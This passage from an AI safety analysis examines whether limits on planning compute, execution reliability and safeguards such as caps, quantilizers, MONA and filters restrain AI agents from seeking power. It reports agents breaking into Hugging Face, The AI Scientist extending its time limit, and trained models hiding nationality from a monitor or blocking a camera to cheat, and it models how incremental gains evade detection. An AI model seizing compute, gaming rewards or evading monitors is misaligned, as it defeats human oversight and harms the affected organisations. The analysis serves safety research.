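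Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with known right answers, where they think the training goals were sound. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic errors to dominate as models improve. The reward hacking that reinforcement learning encourages may be an error of this kind.

### Separating discovery from choice

Extra reasoning can help an agent find a power-seeking option, and it can also help the agent decide against using it. Comparing how often agents misbehave at two levels of reasoning effort mixes these effects. The invented figures below show how misleading that comparison can be.

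| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the option | 20% | 80% |
| Takes it, once found | 50% | 10% |
| Takes it overall | 10% | 8% |

Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that effort hardly matters, although the agent finds the option four times as often with more effort. So a flat or falling rate of taking the option doesn't show that the agent failed to find it. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Mythos 5.2 took forbidden opportunities less often than its predecessor but was probably no worse at noticing them.

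An experiment could separate finding a power-seeking option from choosing it by recording whether the option appears in the agent's reasoning or commands and, separately, whether the agent takes it. Researchers already have most of the tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) scores an agent's reasoning independently of its behavior, including whether the agent understood its situation. *SchemeArena* (2026) examines whether scheming in an agent's reasoning leads to action, and whether agents also take such actions when their reasoning shows no scheming.

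The experiment would also have to vary how well the option is hidden, because the search-cost argument's distinctive prediction concerns this variable. For the coding agent, a password could be in the file it has to edit, in a nearby folder, or behind several steps unrelated to the repair. Current evidence is limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and notes that both relied on artificial crises with explicit goals. Neither study tested whether models acquire resources or take preventive action over a long period.

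*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as submitting a job under somebody else's account. The study changed one condition at a time. Across all conditions, agents took shortcuts that counted as misbehavior in 86 of 1,680 runs, and blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

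In the version where the rules permit the shortcut, an agent that finds it has much less reason to hold back, so how often agents use it roughly indicates how often they find it. Running this version and the forbidden one at several effort levels would show whether more reasoning changes what agents find, what they are willing to do, or both.

Reading the agent's reasoning would miss some discoveries. Yuan and colleagues show that a model can choose deception without leaving a recognizable trace in its text, and several companies reveal only summaries of their models' reasoning. A further group of runs could avoid this problem by telling the agent about the option at the start. Every agent in that group knows about the option, so the share that takes it measures choice alone. Dividing the rate at which unaided agents take the option by this share estimates how often they discover it. With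 the figures in the table, that is 10/50, or 20 percent, at low effort and 8/10, or 80 percent, at high effort.

The estimate assumes that agents treat an option they were told about like one they found themselves. But they might take the message as permission or as a sign of a test, so researchers would need to compare the estimate with evidence of discovery in the agents' reasoning and commands. If both measures of discovery rose with effort, especially for well-hidden options, limited compute had been keeping the agents from finding them. If discovery were already close to 100 percent at low effort, something other than limited compute must have restrained the agents.

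## Does a long plan fail even when it is found?

A planner that has found a thousand-step plan still has to carry it out, and any step can fail. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the plan, an n-step plan succeeds with probability r^n. At r = 99 percent, the coding agent completes its three-step machine-time plan 97 percent of the time and the six-step fix 94 percent of the time. A 100-step plan works 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-step plan works about once in 23,000 attempts.

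Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be. For a success rate of s, the limit is about ln(s)/ln(r) steps. For a 50 percent success rate, the limit is 69 steps if r is 99 percent, 693 if it is 99.9 percent and 6,931 if it is 99.99 percent. Raising r from 99 to 99.9 percent is hard to notice on short tasks, since success on the six-step fix rises only from 94 to 99 percent, but success on the thousand-step plan rises from 0.004 to 37 percent.

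Sinha and colleagues also tested execution separately from planning. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so there was nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error.

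The models also made more mistakes in later turns when the team inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier ones, and this happened even with larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not make more mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

The team then measured how many additions a reasoning model could do in one turn and still get the total right at least 80 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Adding small numbers is much easier than breaking into a network, so these results are weak evidence of how reliably a model would seize control of anything. But they show that a 2025 model could already get through a thousand very easy steps.

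### Errors that an agent can fix

Most of the actions in the attack on Hugging Face failed, but the attack still succeeded. An agent that tries a wrong password can try another, so its success depends on the rate of errors it doesn't recover from. If an agent makes an error in 1 percent of its steps and fixes some share of those errors, its chances of success are as follows.

| Share of errors fixed | Unrecovered errors per step | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed |
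|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it and be able to undo it. The coding agent can learn from a failed test that its repair was wrong, but it has no comparable way to learn that an administrator has become suspicious. Some errors can't be undone. Suppose one error in five alerts somebody who stops the plan. The thousand-step plan then works only 14 percent of the time, even if the agent fixes all its other errors.

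AI agents still rely partly on people to recover when they get stuck. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's agents succeeded at a task after four to eight hours of work, a person had usually stepped in at least once. An agent trying to take over its company's systems would probably have to recover without the staff's help.

### How success falls with task length

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fit fairly well with a simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Its success rate then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of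 one hour would complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. The half-life model predicts that it would succeed 80 percent of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. It predicts 99 percent reliability only on tasks about a seventieth as long as the 50 percent horizon. Ord took the half-life model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4 percent for the 12-hour tasks.

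Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. If T is the 50 percent horizon, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

0.5^((t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is the half-life model, in which the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Constant and falling rates give very different predictions for very long tasks.

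| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 times the 50% horizon | 1 in 10^30 | 0.002% | 2% |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A task 100 times as long would take a person about seven months of full-time work, and seizing control of many systems may take longer. The table shows how poorly we can predict success on such a task. Hamilton stresses that there is too little data on long tasks to choose between curves, and METR's own curve fits about as well. Agents' horizons are also growing. If an agent's horizon becomes ten times as long, the seven-month task will be only 10 times that horizon, which moves it up a row in the table.

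The failure rate may also only appear to fall. Suppose an agent never fails at half of all tasks, and on the other half it has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour. It will complete 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 63 percent of two-hour tasks and 56 percent of three-hour tasks. The overall failure rate seems to fall with time, even though it is constant on each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

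Zhao also found that the same steps can become harder when they are part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, worked through a chain of calculations in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So r^n can overestimate the chance of success as well as underestimate it, because r may fall as n grows.

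#### The newest figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks that staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. If we take three hours as typical and assume a constant failure rate, the agents' half-life rose from about 1.4 hours to 2.7 hours in seven months.

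That is well short of the 12 hours that METR had estimated for an earlier model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but everyday research is probably messier than a test with automatic scoring. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

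METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still weaker where a task calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A long power-seeking plan would need many judgments that nobody can score automatically, such as how much a group of administrators already suspects.

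The horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change how fast they double. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steadily.

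### Planning with an inaccurate model

A planner also has to predict what its steps will lead to. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a planner with an inaccurate model of the world can make better decisions by looking less far ahead. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) divides the planner's loss into two parts. Bias is the loss from giving too little weight to distant results. Variance is the loss from choosing a plan that looks best in the model but isn't the best in reality. A shorter planning horizon increases the bias but reduces the variance, so the total loss tends to be lowest at an intermediate horizon.

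In *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025), long plans can go wrong because the planner mispredicts things it can't control. For example, a hospital can allocate beds during a pandemic, but the spread of the disease determines how many patients arrive. Lefebvre and Durand prove an upper limit on the loss from such mispredictions. The limit is proportional to the size of the prediction error and to γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That fraction is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99, so for the same prediction error, the limit is at least eleven times as high for the more far-sighted planner.

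The planner in these results may still care about the distant future, but it discounts distant results when it plans because it can't predict them well. The coding agent can predict fairly well what will happen if it runs its tests on a borrowed machine. It has almost no idea what its company, the police or other AI systems would be doing by step 600 of a plan to take control of them. It may therefore be right to give that plan very little weight.

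Suppose the agent values lasting control 1,000 times as much as a working program. With a 0.004 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.04 working programs, so the agent should fix the bug instead. But if it values control a million times as much, the attempt is worth about 40 working programs, unless failure would leave it worse off. Poor odds therefore discourage a moderately ambitious planner much more than an extremely ambitious one.

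Poor odds discourage only a planner that knows about them. One that overestimates its chances may try anyway, and a failed attempt could still do a lot of damage. The case for a short planning horizon also gets weaker as the planner's predictions improve. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a planner should look further ahead when it knows more about what it can't control.

### Planning against opponents

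People who notice an attempt to take power will try to stop it, and other AI systems may too, so a plan has to work against their responses. If a defender can respond to each of the coding agent's steps in three ways, the agent's million six-step sequences become 30^6 = 729 million sequences of steps and responses. Even after the agent has settled on six actions, it has to check them against 3^6 = 729 possible series of responses.

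The agent can avoid most of this computation by waiting for each reply and then planning again. But it has to take the early steps before it knows whether the later ones will still be possible.

Opponents also make each step less likely to succeed. Suppose each step succeeds 99 percent of the time until somebody notices the plan, and 90 percent after that. Once somebody notices, the next 50 steps will all succeed only 0.5 percent of the time. We can't estimate the size of this effect from METR's original data because, as Ord notes, its tasks involved no interaction with other agents. The hospital example also leaves it out, since a virus doesn't change its behavior to keep the hospital from allocating its beds.

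But real defenders are often slow. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from their first commands on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days after an agent first read files there. A plan that takes hours may be finished before anybody responds, but one that takes months will probably have to survive many responses.

Failure can also be bad for the AI, which is why Carlsmith includes failure aversion among the AI's incentives. The coding agent may lose only the borrowed machine if someone notices it, but the company will probably shut the agent down or retrain it if someone catches it taking over the network. The agent also can't count on making up for poor odds with many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.004 percent chance of success, it would take 23,000 independent attempts to reach a 63 percent chance that at least one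 succeeds, and the first attempt somebody detects is likely to make the rest harder.

### Gaining power step by step

Collecting small gains one at a time makes a path to power easier to find and also easier to follow. The agent keeps what it has gained when a later attempt fails, and it never has to predict what will happen at step 600.

Suppose the thousand steps consist of 100 separate gains that take 10 steps each. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, an attempt at one gain succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the only loss from a failed attempt is time, the agent can try again, and it will need about 111 attempts on average to make all 100 gains. The same thousand steps as a single plan without recovery would succeed 0.004 percent of the time.

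This works only as long as the agent can try again after a failure. If some failed attempts lead people to shut it down for good, its chances of success fall quickly.

| Share of failed attempts that end in permanent shutdown | Chance of making all 100 gains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0.004% |

The table also assumes that every gain is equally hard to make. More computing power might let the agent check its work more carefully, making later gains easier. If its error rate started at 1 percent per step and halved after every gain, it would have an 82 percent chance of never making an error, however many gains it attempted. If resistance doubled its error rate after every gain instead, it would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of making six gains in a row without an error. Small gains, such as a borrowed machine or a leftover password, may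 go unnoticed and cause no resistance, but control over many systems is much harder to hide from the people who were using them.

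## Can a limit on planning compute serve as a safeguard?

If an agent needs a lot of compute to find dangerous plans, its developers might hope to keep it safe by capping the compute it can spend. A cap works only if there is some budget B for which

compute needed for the useful plans ≤ B < compute needed for the dangerous plans.

If the coding agent searches blindly, any compute cap that lets it find the six-step fix also lets it find the three-step plan for getting extra machine time. It may have to try 1,111,110 sequences to find the fix but only 1,110 to find the machine-time plan. The same cap prevents the agent from finding the thousand-step seizure of control as a single plan. But it doesn't stop an agent that collects three-step gains one at a time, because finding a thousand steps this way takes only about a third as much search as finding the fix.

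Learned heuristics can make one of the two short plans much easier to find than the other. An agent that has trained only on ordinary repairs finds the fix within 11 partial plans and may need 3,700 to find the machine-time plan. A cap of 100 would then allow the fix and probably exclude the machine-time plan. But the cap also has to be large enough for the hardest job the developer wants done. If each step has a learned probability of 0.9, a 50-step repair can take 9,700 partial plans, and a cap that allows it is well above the 3,700 that the machine-time plan may need. If borrowing machines had often helped during training, the agent would find the machine-time plan sooner than the fix, and no cap could allow the fix while excluding that plan.

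### How caps leak

A developer could cap the compute for each call to a model, but agents rarely finish a job in one call. Suppose each call can examine 100,000 sequences. If the agent records where it stopped, twelve calls can cover all 1,111,110 sequences. Twelve copies could also divide the sequences and finish in the time of one call. Even if the calls share no information and each guesses six-step sequences at random, twelve calls have a 70 percent chance of finding the fix.

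*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues for similar reasons that regulators can't rely on limiting the compute a model uses when it runs. Several people may run the same agent without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a loophole. An agent may also store a result that a different agent later retrieves, as OpenAI's test agents did when they left notes for each other.

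A fixed cap also becomes weaker as training improves. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times as much training had about the same effect as fifteen times as much search, so keeping a cap fixed while training grows tenfold is like raising the cap about fifteen-fold. Osogami adds that an agent that keeps learning can find a good series of steps through a long search and then train on it, so that it needs no search the next time. After each round of training, developers would have to measure again how much compute it takes to find dangerous plans, and they can only do this for plans they have thought of.

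Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent can take on its own. In the simplest version, agents could take T steps in a row once people knew that sequences of T − 1 steps carried very low risk. Actions are easier to count than reasoning, and this limit targets long plans that could cause a global catastrophe, not three-step ones. But it would have to cover groups as well as individual agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the company recorded about 17,600 actions, an average of only about 25 per agent.

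### A tight cap makes compute worth taking

A cap on planning compute gives the agent a reason to seek more only if the cap leaves too little for its task. Suppose the developer limits the coding agent to 500,000 sequences. The agent uses 111,110 of them on sequences of up to five steps, and the rest give it a 39 percent chance of finding the fix. Another 500,000 would raise that chance to 89 percent. The agent will also have found the machine-time plan early in its search. If the cap doesn't apply to borrowed machines, the agent now has a strong reason to choose that plan, which was only a convenience before the cap.

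Time limits can greatly reduce an agent's score. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports that an agent running on GLM 5.3 scored 23.9 points overall but 35.6 on the attempts it finished on time. It ran out of time or hit an error in 32.3 percent of attempts. More time would probably recover less than the full 11.7 points, because the unfinished problems are likely to be harder. Better agent software can also reduce the loss. The model HY4 lost 4.9 points to timeouts with one agent program and 2.5 with another.

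In 2024, Sakana AI and its university partners introduced The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. Sakana AI reported that when an experiment took too long, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces the system's change to the code. In another run, according to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the system's code kept relaunching itself, and somebody had to intervene.

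This is a very small case of a system acquiring compute. Changing the limit took hardly any planning, and the limit applied to the running time of experiments, not to the system's reasoning. It isn't clear that the system broke a rule, and a junior engineer who misunderstood the job might have made the same change. The instructions Sakana released don't mention the time limit, which seems to have been in the experiment script the system was supposed to edit.

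But the system did treat the limit as an obstacle to finishing the experiment, as a planner using means-ends analysis would. The released version enforces the limit in a separate program that the system isn't supposed to edit. This is a sensible precaution for any cap, but an agent that needs more compute could still look for it elsewhere.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Developers can also restrict which plans an agent picks. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan if, for example, a person were doing the job. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

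Suppose power-seeking plans have a total probability of e in the base distribution. In the worst case, all of them are in the best fraction q, where they make up a share of e/q. The quantilizer therefore picks one with a probability of at most

e / q.

If e is one in a million and q is 1 percent, the limit is one in 10,000. By the same reasoning, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from picking plans directly from the base distribution.

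A planner that draws 100 plans from the base distribution and takes the best has the same limit of one in 10,000, because the chance that any of the 100 is power-seeking is at most 100 × e. So a cap on the number of plans can guarantee a low risk of power-seeking, but only if the planner samples them from a distribution in which such plans are rare.

The limit also applies to useful plans, however good they are. If only one plan in a million repairs the program, a 1 percent quantilizer will find a repair at most once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer is therefore useful when good plans are common in the base distribution and dangerous ones are much rarer than q. An agent that has learned to make ordinary repairs might meet this condition, since its six-step fix has a probability of 0.9^6, or 53 percent.

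Learned habits weaken the guarantee by raising e, as the table shows.

| Base rate of power-seeking, e | Limit when q is 10% | Limit when q is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | No protection |

Suppose the base distribution comes from the coding agent's own learned action probabilities. If the agent has trained only on ordinary repairs, it gives the machine-time plan a probability of 0.00081, and a 1 percent quantilizer picks that plan at most 8 percent of the time. If borrowing machines often helped during training, the plan might have a probability of 0.9^3, or about 0.73, and the quantilizer would offer no protection.

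It's also hard to check that e is low. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a well-trained model may give an unsafe response about once in a million attempts, which ordinary testing with ten responses per prompt would almost never reveal. A developer would need about three million samples with no power-seeking plans to be 95 percent confident that e is below one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer samples. It draws them from a second model that is more likely to misbehave, then corrects for the difference between the two models. The method helps only with behavior the tester can recognize.

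An imitation of trustworthy people may not be a safe base either. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving too far from a base model that predicts what people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this penalty can fail to control an advanced agent when the base model is an ideal statistical predictor of a trusted person. Because the predictor is uncertain about what that person would do, it can assign some probability to things the person would never do.

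Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simple games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored on how far right it was, so a program that maximized its score parked on the hill to the right. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned, so a maximizer made it fall over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three games. They did much better than plain imitation of human players in the hopping game at the strictest setting, but somewhat worse in the other two.

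Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on how the score is wrong. Quantilizers give the best guarantee when the score may be far too high for some plans but is never much too low. If it may be far too low, either imitation or maximization gives a better guarantee.

Another problem is that the limit weakens over long tasks. If an agent quantilizes each of six decisions separately with a q of 1 percent, the limit can grow by a factor of 100 at each decision, or 10^12 overall. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but assumes a kind of independence between the decisions' costs. A plan to gain power in stages could violate this assumption, because each gain may make the next one more dangerous. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a researcher who wrote a related proposal called how to train a quantilizer an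 open problem.

### Training without a long view

A cap on an agent's reasoning doesn't affect strategies that the agent has already learned. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with a training method that they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors an action according to the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

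A large reward at the end can therefore reinforce a long series of preparations, even if nobody understands why they worked. MONA uses only

r₁ + a₁,

where r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that seem useful to the overseer.

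Suppose the coding agent takes one step to find an idle machine, one to log in and one to run its tests. Only the last step saves time. Ordinary training would also reinforce the first two steps if the result came quickly, while MONA would reinforce them only if the overseer approved.

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested MONA in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made it easy to write a program that passed. The model trained with MONA received a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

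In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the model with ordinary training learned to hide it in the tone of the text. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

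The third setting was a small grid where an agent could push boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reexamined the published data. In that data, agents with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of games, while agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

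In this grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps training took into account. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all when the overseer's estimates were less accurate. Even with large errors, there was a horizon that gave good results without cheating, though a developer might not know in advance which one.

The overseer must also avoid judging steps by their actual results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the agent again learned to hide nationality, because the tone of the text influenced those decisions.

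In practice, the overseers will probably be trained models. Heath tested a trained overseer in the grid and found no cheating in the best run, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of games. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The lack of cheating is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the agent had barely learned the task.

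MONA doesn't prevent an agent from cheating in a single step. The programming model, for example, could write code that recognized each expected test and returned the stored answer. If the coding agent can rent a machine and run its tests with one command, the machine-time plan becomes a single step. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Under MONA, the agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, and it keeps any strategies it learned from text.

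MONA discourages plans that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a mistake until they saw how well it worked, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. In January 2025, the team advised against using MONA for existing systems because the harm they could do was still limited. The case for using it is stronger now that OpenAI's agents have learned in training to look for workarounds and later used similar methods against another company.

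### Filtering the plans

A filter removes dangerous options based on their content, regardless of their length. It can also make useful plans easier to find. If the developer removes the coding agent's option to contact outside machines, nine actions remain at each step instead of ten, and the number of six-step sequences falls from 1,000,000 to 531,441. The filter hinders the agent only when a job requires another machine, and the agent can then ask for one.

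For a language model, the filter can work on each token (a word or part of a word). *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a method that estimates how safe the text would be after each possible next token and excludes any token that scores below a threshold. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the model behaves normally as long as every continuation seems safe. But a power-seeking plan may start with words that look harmless, such as "Check which machines are idle", which could begin either a plan to steal computing time or a routine report.

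*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) proposes letting a system take only those actions that it can verify as safe using a model of the world. This keeps the probability of a disastrous decision below a chosen limit. If the model is poor, the system can verify very few actions and may end up doing nothing. A strict filter may therefore be useful for repairing programs but not for running a country.

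An imperfect filter is more likely to fail as the planner gets more compute. Suppose a power-seeking plan has 10,000 variants and the filter misses one in 1,000 at random. A planner that examines 100 variants has about a 10 percent chance of finding one that the filter misses, while a planner that examines all of them should find about ten. A cap on compute makes the filter more reliable by limiting how many variants the planner can try, even if the cap can't rule out the plan by itself.

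Farquhar and colleagues consider limits on actions a sensible precaution, but mainly in settings that people understand well, where there are few ways to reach each outcome. A system that manages the workload of a data center could be allowed to choose any settings within a safe range. Such a range is much harder to define for an agent that can write and run any program.

### Limiting the resources for training

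Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Under their proposal, governments would require reports and control production, including the resources needed to build these agents.

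The case for a ban is that these agents are hard to test. An agent given a real chance to escape human control during a test might take it, and one that recognized a fake chance could behave well until the test was over. Michael Cohen said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy that researchers could fool agents for years and publish hundreds of papers on the method, but that all of those papers would become irrelevant once an agent recognized the deception.

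The proposal requires a way to identify dangerous agents before anyone builds them, and the main candidate is training compute. That is a sensible measure if much of the search happens during training. Cohen suggested the threshold might be between 10^20-something and 10^30-something operations, a range that shows how little anyone knows about where to set it. Cohen accepts that a ban would also stop some harmless systems, but would exempt systems that only imitate people, however well they do it.

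That exemption is hard to apply to current language models, because developers first train them to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning, which Cohen regards as more dangerous. In his September 2024 interview, Cohen attributed the models' strength mainly to imitation. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning for agents, so more of today's systems would probably fall under the ban.

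Osogami objects that training compute is an inadequate measure for agents that get much of their ability from reasoning when they run. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper over time to train a model to a given level. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, a developer could reach it after five years with 1/32 of the original amount. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would affect more and more developers.

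Laws based on training compute have required much less than a ban. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must meet extra obligations, such as providing technical documentation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used training compute as a criterion, but President Trump revoked it. Cohen said that SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, hardly dealt with loss of control.

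A ban on long-term planning agents would sacrifice more than the other safeguards, because it would rule out many of the most valuable uses of AI, such as running a company for years. Carlsmith thinks people can probably still get a large amount of useful work from AIs that care only about the near future or don't make coherent plans. Cohen has also designed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. Like Drexler's services, it could plan without limit and would still have no reason to seek power outside its task. But this design wouldn't suit a company that needs answers every second, because the company would have to wait for someone to open the door.
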